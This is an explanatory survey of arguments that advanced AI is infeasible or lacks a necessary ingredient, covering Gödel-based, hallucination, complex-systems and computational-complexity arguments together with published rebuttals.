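# Arguments that advanced AI is infeasible or lacks a necessary ingredient

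## What claims of infeasibility assert

An infeasibility argument is an argument that some kind of AI system cannot reach a stated capability, or cannot reach it with obtainable resources. Philosophers, mathematicians, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have all made such arguments. Today they are usually about large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some arguments rely on a theorem, others on limits to the supply of data or computing power. Many depend on a missing-ingredient claim, which is that a capability requires something specific that current systems lack, such as a body or symbols.

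People of similar standing in the field disagree sharply on this question. In February 2026 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who had recently left Meta, told a summit in India that LLMs are a dead end on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent. He was still comfortable with that figure in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

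Strictly speaking, Legg and LeCun could both be right. Legg's forecast concerns a date, and it would come true if a design quite unlike today's models got there first. They also have different targets. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, but authors differ on the test. Legg defines minimal AGI, in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI adds exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg would consider the goal reached when a system passes all the typical tasks and teams of people with full access to its workings have searched for months without finding a weak point. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks humans are specialised too, and he prefers "human-level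 intelligence".

### How present systems work

An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of text. LeCun puts a typical training set at about 20 trillion tokens in an interview covered by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026).

The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the numbers through a stack of layers. Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw on the parts of the preceding text that matter most at each point. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same number of sequential steps for a hard token as for an easy one. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Researchers call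 this process autoregressive generation.

The network learns to predict through training, without anyone writing down the rules. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The error falls fairly regularly as the model, the data and the computing power grow. Researchers call a formula fitted to this pattern a scaling law.

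Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to rewarded attempts. In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check the answer, so rewards are easy to assign. Developers have used this method to produce models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each written step goes back into the network as input, so a long chain lets the system perform many more computations in sequence than its layers alone would allow.

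Developers also build agents by running models in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter, a browser or a memory store. Surrounding software carries out the model's commands and returns the results, which the model uses to generate its next command. The phrase "present systems" can therefore refer to a bare network, a network with a chain of thought, or an agent with tools, and a limit on the bare network does not necessarily apply to the agent.

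### What counts as dangerous

Some infeasibility arguments concern AGI, while others are meant to show that AI will not become dangerous. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. The most common concerns in these policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some policies also include a model's ability to copy itself across servers and fund its own operation, or to manipulate people on a large scale.

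The companies' definitions can be concrete. The severe harms in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in losses, from a single incident to which a model materially contributed. A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattack if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra met this threshold. None of these definitions mentions understanding or generality, so even a sound argument that LLMs will never understand the world would need a further step to show how dangerous they can become.

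### Four meanings of "cannot"

People who say that AI "cannot" do something may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that human-level AI is impossible in principle means that no computer of any design could ever achieve it, however much was spent on it. Only a theorem or a philosophical argument about computation itself could support this claim. Arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorems are of this kind. Failures by particular machines lend it little support, since the next machine may differ.

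A problem is intractable when a computer could solve it in principle but the resources required grow too fast with the size of the problem. Suppose the only way to find the best selection from *n* items is to check all 2ⁿ possible selections. At a billion checks per second, 60 items take about 37 years and 90 items take about 39 billion years. A computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. Proofs of intractability usually concern the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size. The average case, meaning the inputs that typically occur, may be much easier, and a good approximation may be enough. Someone who argues that human-like intelligence is intractable has to show that it requires solving a version of the problem that is intractable.

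LeCun's claim is about one method, the LLM. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes his view that LLMs that write code are useful but "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He has raised $1.03 billion for a company that will try another method, which suggests he thinks the goal is possible. The company's method is based on world models, which are internal representations that let a system predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Claims about a method are hard to assess because it is hard to say where the method ends. LeCun's claim is bold if a system that also learns from images, practises by trial and error and uses tools is still an LLM, but if each addition makes it something else, the claim is safe and no longer describes anything that companies sell.

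The remaining claim is only that AGI will not arrive soon. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, writes "We won't see AGI this decade". He adopts the strict definition used by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, under which AGI must have *all* the cognitive capabilities of humans, up to those of an Einstein or a Mozart. Hassabis also requires physical skill. Marcus's claim is a forecast that can be checked when the decade ends. It is also closer to Legg's position than it looks, because Legg expected in December 2025 that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years, which puts it in the early 2030s.

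These claims cannot be neatly ranked by strength. If human-level AI is impossible in principle, or truly intractable, it will not come soon or by any method. But the claim that LLMs are a dead end implies a delay only if every other route is also long. The word "infeasible" often means even less than "not soon". Bengio and colleagues wrote that "for now" reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible", but on the trend they describe, AI systems would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030.

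Evidence for a narrow claim is easily mistaken for evidence for a broader one. In his speech in India, LeCun compared the stock of public text with what a small child sees, and concluded that nobody can reach human-level intelligence "by training only on text". Even if the comparison is right, it counts only against training on text alone. It does not show that LLMs are a dead end, because developers already go beyond text. GPT-5, an example from Bengio and colleagues, also processes images and audio, and reinforcement learning gives models experience that no one had to write down beforehand. The broader claim therefore depends on LeCun's other arguments, which concern predicting the consequences of actions.

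### The premises an argument needs

Whatever its subject, an argument that present systems cannot do a task needs four premises:

1. Limit: no system of class C can do more than L, or none can with obtainable resources.
2. Excess: the task demands more than L.
3. Membership: the systems that people really use belong to C.
4. No remedy: no affordable addition takes those systems out of C or lifts the limit.

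If all four are true, the conclusion follows. When an author proves something, it is nearly always the limit, which is often the least disputed part.

Proving that a task exceeds a mathematical limit requires a mathematical description of the task, and "human-level intelligence" has none. An author may therefore prove something about a precisely defined substitute and then state the conclusion about human-level intelligence.

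A product does not belong to the class of systems a theorem covers if the theorem describes only one of its components. Bengio and colleagues point out that ChatGPT combines several models with web access, content processing and other software. A result about one network that runs once, without tools, may be correct but reveal little about ChatGPT.

The weakest part of a claim of infeasibility is usually the assertion that no remedy exists, since it covers additions that nobody has thought of yet. A remedy can be as simple as a change of prompt. Bengio and colleagues recount how language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, so their earlier failures did not show a fixed limit.

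That case also shows why it is hard to infer a limit from test results. A score depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a failed test is only weak evidence for a limit. A high score may also reflect memory if the test questions or their answers were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, so a passed test is good evidence against a limit only when contamination is unlikely.

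### How a missing ingredient can turn out

A missing-ingredient claim has the same form, where C is the class of systems without the ingredient and the limit is that nothing in C can do the task. This claim alone is not an infeasibility argument, because it leaves open whether someone can supply the ingredient. In Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), for example, Hassabis names continual learning, memory and reasoning as problems that researchers still have to solve, but he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

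Such a claim can remain open or turn out in one of three ways. The first is that developers add the missing ingredient. In March 2024 Legg said that models blurted out answers and still needed to think deliberately, by making a plan, criticising it, acting, observing the result and planning again. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) quotes him as saying "We're not quite there yet" and reports that he expected models to get there soon. Models with trained chains of thought have since become mainstream, and agents now act and observe in a loop. Performance on hard problems rose when the ingredient was added, which supports the original diagnosis but does not prove that the ingredient was strictly necessary. Anyone who had concluded from the same diagnosis that the approach was finished was mistaken, because a remedy existed.

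A network can also learn the ingredient without anyone building it in. In image models, the textbook case, early layers learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces and objects, although no engineer programmed an edge detector. A critic who said that recognising faces requires detecting edges could have been right about the requirement, but wrong to assume that a system lacks whatever its designers did not put there. Researchers usually have to look inside a network to establish that it has learned an ingredient, because good performance alone is equally consistent with the task never having required it.

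The remaining possibility is that the ingredient isn't necessary, at least for the task in question. Hindustan Times quotes LeCun as granting that LLMs are strong in code, mathematics and law, while he denies that they have a basic understanding of the physical world. If he is right on both counts, those fields require little or no such understanding. (If he is wrong about the second, the models learned it from their data, as with the edge detectors.) His claim may still hold for a robot that has to tidy a kitchen, but its defenders have to say which tasks it covers. His concession about code is a problem for anyone who hopes that the missing ingredient will keep AI harmless, because cyberattackers also work on software.

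## Incompleteness, undecidability and complex systems

The best-known attempt to prove that no computer could ever match a human starts from a theorem in mathematical logic.

### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F that can express ordinary arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in F. He coded sentences as numbers, which let him write an arithmetical statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in F". If F proved this statement, F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore does not prove it, so the statement is true.

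The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose from 1989, that this separates people from machines:

1. Suppose a machine could prove everything that a human mathematician can. Its output would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
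4. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, whichever machine it is.

The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and F can normally prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything the mathematician can prove, so the mathematician would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to contradiction. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) points out in a short review of the dispute that humans cannot be certain of that either. Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege founded arithmetic on axioms he took to be evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. People are also not obviously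 exempt from Gödel-like limits. Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though everyone else can see that it is true.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower theorem that makes the assumption explicit. They consider an AI system A that judges whether programs finish and may answer "don't know". A program G runs A on G itself, loops forever if A answers that G finishes, and otherwise stops. If A never makes a false claim, it cannot answer that G finishes, so G does finish. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can therefore prove that G finishes, which is a problem A cannot solve. They conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, where "human-level" means able to solve every problem instance that a human can provably solve.

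The person's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that A is accurate. Another program given the same assumption could produce the same short proof, so the theorem does not separate people from computers in general. It also does not apply to a system that is occasionally wrong, as human experts are.

### The diagonal proof that every model errs

LLMs sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no LLM can be free of them under its definition. The paper assumes a truth function that assigns one correct answer to every possible question, and it counts any departure from that function as a hallucination.

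The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate it. List the models one by one, counting each stage of training as a separate model. The list can include every existing LLM and infinitely many others. Then list all possible questions and write the answers in a table:

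| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on down the endless list. To get infinitely many errors from each model, Xu and colleagues allow any text as an answer, and choose the truth for question *n* so that it differs from the answers of all the models from 1 to *n*. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later one. (The corresponding proof by Mohsin and colleagues has a slip in its indexing and, as written, guarantees only one error per model.)

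The proof is valid, but it constructs its truth function from the models' own answers, solely to contradict them. That function has no connection to chemistry, law or history. It is also computable, so some program that is not on the list answers every question correctly. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That does not show that the questions people ask have a truth function of this kind.

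Mohsin and colleagues also give a version of the argument about a genuine question, whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, a programmer could in principle correct it with a finite table of exceptions, and the corrected model would be right about every program, which Turing proved impossible. So any model that always answers yes or no is wrong about infinitely many programs. But nobody has shown that people can answer correctly for every program either.

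None of these proofs gives an error rate, because a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that users almost never ask. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about only the first 20 questions errs about once in a million uses. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove more generally that enough good data and a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even where the diagonal proof holds. The diagonal proof therefore does not explain frequent errors, although the paper does not show that enough data exists for any particular subject.

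In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of argument to derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The bound assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it assigns match how often things are true. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, but later training can undo it.

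### Abstaining, and what it costs

Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable for language models in general. Their counterexample is a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is not very useful, but it never states a falsehood. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain.

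Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that any model that answers some question outside its training data will be wrong in *some* formal world, again one constructed to make it wrong. They also say their theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from another source, such as a search engine or a database.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) describes a logical limit on assistants that abstain to avoid errors. Given a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic, an ideal assistant would answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, and would abstain only on the rest. No program that always finishes can do this. To avoid errors, it must also abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. A program that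 searches through all possible proofs would eventually answer these, but it would run for ever on statements the theory neither proves nor refutes. The limit does not apply in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every question. Imamura stresses that the result concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often deployed systems err.

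In practice, how many correct answers a model must withhold to avoid errors depends on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this with a well-calibrated model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5 percent, the model has to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. That is a serious loss for a product, but it arises because this particular model is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it could shrink as models improve.

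The proofs of unavoidable error all show that no computable system is perfect on certain unlimited sets of questions. As arguments against human-level AI, they lack what the previous section called the excess premise. People aren't perfect on these questions either, so a machine can match people without being perfect.

### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a claim from their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of that system, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model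 complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence generates. Their argument does not use Gödel's theorems or diagonalisation.

They call a system complex when its parts depend on one another, it never settles into equilibrium, its behaviour changes with context, and its range of possible states changes as it evolves. The formal core of their argument is that such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history does not equal the average across all possible histories.

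They explain the idea with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, which suggests a gain of 5 percent per round. But a player who wins one round and loses one has multiplied their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent per round. After 100 rounds starting from $100, the average wealth across all possible players is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. A few enormous winners pull the average above what almost all players end up with.

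Machine learning relies on averages too. Training reduces a model's average error on a sample, and the standard guarantee that the model will do well later applies only if later cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so no sample is adequate and the guarantee never applies.

However, the gamble is non-ergodic and a few lines of arithmetic model it completely, so non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, so the impossibility has to come from the other features on their list, and they offer no comparable derivation for those. The missing guarantee also proves less than they need. Without it, a model *may* fail on new cases, but whether it does, and how badly, has to be tested.

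### Does matching people require an exact model?

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) examines the book's argument premise by premise. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, Buffalo, objects most to the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. He distinguishes emulation from simulation. Two programs that sort a list by different methods simulate each other because they produce the same result, but neither emulates the other because their internal steps differ. He argues that AI needs at most a simulation, and that it need not simulate any particular person, because human abilities vary and a machine only has to fall within their range.

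Everyday experience supports his argument. Nobody can predict what a colleague will say next week, yet a replacement can do the colleague's job without any mathematical model of the colleague, exact or approximate. Rapaport adds that people also must act on partial models of the world, because anyone who tried to consider everything could not act at all. The book requires self-driving cars to be as reliable as mathematical proof, a standard no human driver meets.

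The book answers that even approximations must fail, because their results drift exponentially away from reality. This is a problem for long-range forecasts, but it matters less to a system that keeps observing and correcting itself. A driver, for example, can respond to traffic as it changes without predicting it an hour ahead.

One of the book's specific claims was that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. That claim has held up poorly. In 2023 Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably gives such responses, although he denied that it understands them. If he is right, developers achieved this without the model of language that the book said they would need.

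Rapaport also finds that the book uses "cannot" in two senses. Sometimes it means that no *existing* mathematics can model complex systems, and sometimes that no mathematics ever could. The first claim may be true, but it leaves room for new discoveries. To establish the second, Landgrebe and Smith would need something like Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will stop, and they don't have one. Instead, they say that the necessary advance would surpass the invention of calculus, and they cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out.

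In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests made of constantly renewed material that no model has seen. They distrust most existing benchmark scores, partly because of contamination. But they acknowledge that models keep making smaller but measurable progress on tests designed to resist contamination, which fits poorly with a claim of impossibility.

### The brain as proof of possibility

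An obvious objection to the claim that machines cannot be intelligent is that brains are physical. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a conjecture now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He had a quantum computer in mind, because a classical one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems by his strict standard. If the conjecture is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

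Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. The first of their three replies is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. This is correct, so the objection does not *prove* that AGI is possible. But someone who claims that AGI is impossible needs a reason to think the principle is false for brains, and gaps in present physics are not such a reason.

Their second reply is that a simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as of the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and that nobody could obtain these. They are surely right about copying a brain particle by particle, but here they give up the claim that simulation is impossible in principle. They say they do not regard the dynamics of a complex system as uncomputable once known, and they describe their position as the "in-practice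 unobtainability of relevant models". They also assume that someone must have the specification before such a system can be produced. Evolution produced brains without one, every child grows a brain that nobody has modelled, and developers train neural networks without writing down the function that the network ends up computing.

Finally, Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and would not predict an open, changing environment. But the person whose brain was simulated could not predict that environment either. Connected to suitable senses and limbs, the simulation would cope with surprises as well as that person did, which would be enough for human-level intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such surprises without preparation. On their materialist view, then, humans are physical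 systems that have this ability without a complete model of the world.

The fact that the brain has this ability does not show that LLMs can acquire it. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger against defenders of neural networks who appeal to the universal approximation theorems. These theorems state that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, but they do not show that training on a finite amount of data will find such a network.

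## Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human abilities could exist. But they present a proof that learning such a program from data is intractable, meaning that nobody could do it with realistic resources.

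### Hard problems and reductions

Suppose a delivery firm has parcels weighing 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 15 kilograms and wants to split the weight equally between two vans. A proposed answer is easy to check by addition. For example, 4 + 7 + 15 and 5 + 9 + 12 both make 26. Finding the answer takes trial and error, and every extra parcel doubles the number of ways to divide the load. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. It belongs to the class P if a computer can also *find* the answer in polynomial time.

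Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they were the same, there would be fast methods for solving giant sudokus, planning the world's shipping and breaking the best encryption (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

A reduction is a method for solving one problem with a solver for another. If a program could quickly tell whether some selection of parcels weighs exactly a given amount, a firm could use it to load two vans equally, by asking for half the total weight. Exact selection is therefore at least as hard as equal loading. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and both parcel problems are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no program can solve either of them in polynomial time in every case.

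NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so most real cases may still be easy. If the weights are whole numbers up to 50 kilograms, a program can solve the problem for 1,000 parcels by listing the totals it can reach with the first parcel, then with the first two, and so on. That takes at most 50 million steps, which a computer can do quickly. The hard cases have weights with hundreds of digits, which real parcels don't have. A program that handled only real parcels would not contradict the problem's NP-hardness, and it would be useless in a reduction that produced 300-digit weights.

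### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build human-like AI under better conditions than any real engineer enjoys. Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behaviour that a person might display in it. The pairs come from a probability distribution called D. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

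Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation *s*. The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour chosen blindly is human-like. For example, if people might display 2 of 8 possible behaviours, blind choice succeeds 25 percent of the time. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which A has to beat blind choice. It can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its probability of success meets the same condition.

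Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They deliberately made its requirements modest, because if meeting even these is intractable, building a convincing artificial human should be harder still.

Their proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of pairs (x, y), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver is promised that either some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that length does better than a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. The solver has to say which is true. Encryption suggests why this may be hard. The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, but a short program containing the key predicts it perfectly. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard.

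The reduction then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

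If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a reasonable probability of finding a program that beats chance, so enough runs will almost certainly produce one. If no program beats chance, nothing M produces will pass the test. M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. It is widely assumed that no efficient method, even a randomized one, exists for such problems. If that assumption is right, M cannot exist.

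Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves unlike people in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks in undemanding tests. They extend the conclusion to individual capacities such as language and reasoning, because these must also handle an unlimited range of situations.

### Human behaviour or any data at all?

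In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap at step 2, which is that the argument uses D in two senses. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The reduction therefore gives M data that may have nothing to do with people. M might fail on those data and still work well on human behaviour, just as the program that loads real parcels can't load parcels with 300-digit weights.

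The appendix to the original paper does require M to learn regardless of the distribution. The proof is valid under that definition, as Guerzhoy accepts, but AI-by-Learning then means learning any efficiently computable pattern. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), Leslie Valiant observed as early as 1984 that cryptographic assumptions imply this is infeasible, since a pseudorandom function is by definition one that nobody can learn in polynomial time. People cannot learn such functions from examples either, so a machine does not need this ability to match people.

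To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same because the proof doesn't use any facts about people. The proof would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet pictures is intractable, but neural networks have been doing this successfully since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that ImageNet is a limited task, and they do allow that learning may work for small *n*. But the proof would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint is intractable, and that task stays easy however many pixels the picture has.

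One possible defence of the theorem is that human behaviour might be nearly as varied as an arbitrary distribution. People can follow all sorts of algorithms, including ciphers, so perhaps some of what they do is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that this defence works. Human working memory is small, so people usually do long calculations on paper, and learning this behaviour may be much easier if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, the task can be pointless. For example, no one can predict a message encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random key used only once), and no one would expect an AI to do so.

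This defence faces a further difficulty because AI-by-Learning sets a low bar. An AI could fail on every cipher and still beat blind choice across human behaviour as a whole. The bar is especially low in conversation, because a random string of characters is almost never something a person would say. A chatbot that answers "Fine, thanks" to "How are you?" already does far better than blind choice. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing AI systems fail to meet their standard, but they infer this from the theorem. Strictly, the formula concerns ever longer situations, which no finite set of tests can cover, but at the lengths people use, the inference looks plainly wrong.

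Guerzhoy's rebuttal came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by members of the original team, still cites the theorem as having shown that scaling AI up to human-level cognition is intractable, and adds that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. Its main text doesn't discuss the objection about D. To answer that objection, the team would need a mathematical description of the distribution of human behaviour and a proof that learning this distribution is hard. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning it is easy, and agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

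### No free lunch and inductive bias

A related argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen six of the answers. The other two answers have four possible combinations. If all four are equally likely, the learner will get one of the two right on average whatever it predicts, so the six answers it has seen don't help.

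Learning works only when some patterns are more likely than others and the learner favours the likely ones. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, which means it applied the same small pattern detectors all over a picture. Once such a network has learned to detect an ear in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. This suits photographs because objects can appear in any position. The same bias would not help with pictures made of random dots.

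Subset parity shows how much the choice of learning method matters. In this problem, someone secretly picks some positions in a string of *n* bits, and the learner has to predict whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. An Alignment Forum post, *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, discusses a theorem about training neural networks by gradient descent, the usual method of making many small adjustments that reduce error. According to the theorem, the probability that such training reaches even 51 percent accuracy in polynomial time is exponentially small in *n*. Yet the rule is simple, and linear algebra can recover the secret positions from little more than *n* error-free examples.

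The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to human learners, so they cannot show that machines must fall short of people. A sceptic can still argue that people have a bias suited to human life, and that nobody knows how to give it to a machine. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find the right bias for AGI, but knows of no proof that they can't. This argument depends on what training achieves in practice, not on a theorem about all possible problems.

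Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from human origins in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language, and producing such beings is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This counts against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically" intractable, but much less against the claim that *learning it from samples of behaviour* is intractable, because evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour. Evolution also took billions of years and a whole planet, and a polynomial-time process on that scale could still cost more than any company could pay.

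### Do hard problems cap what AI can do?

Other sceptics accept that AI may match people but argue that computational complexity will stop it from getting far ahead. Keith Adams, who helped to start the AI research laboratory FAIR, objects in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that forecasts about superintelligence rely on a word that nobody has defined, whereas hardness has a precise definition and a body of theorems. Those theorems apply to every possible algorithm on any kind of computer that people know how to build, so greater intelligence doesn't get around them. Hard problems are also common, such as planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities or choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Adams expects such problems to limit AI, just as they limit people, and suggests that engineers could use them to build further barriers, as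 cryptographers already do.

The writer Ramez Naam applied the idea to AI that designs better AI. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Improvement would then slow to a stop instead of accelerating.

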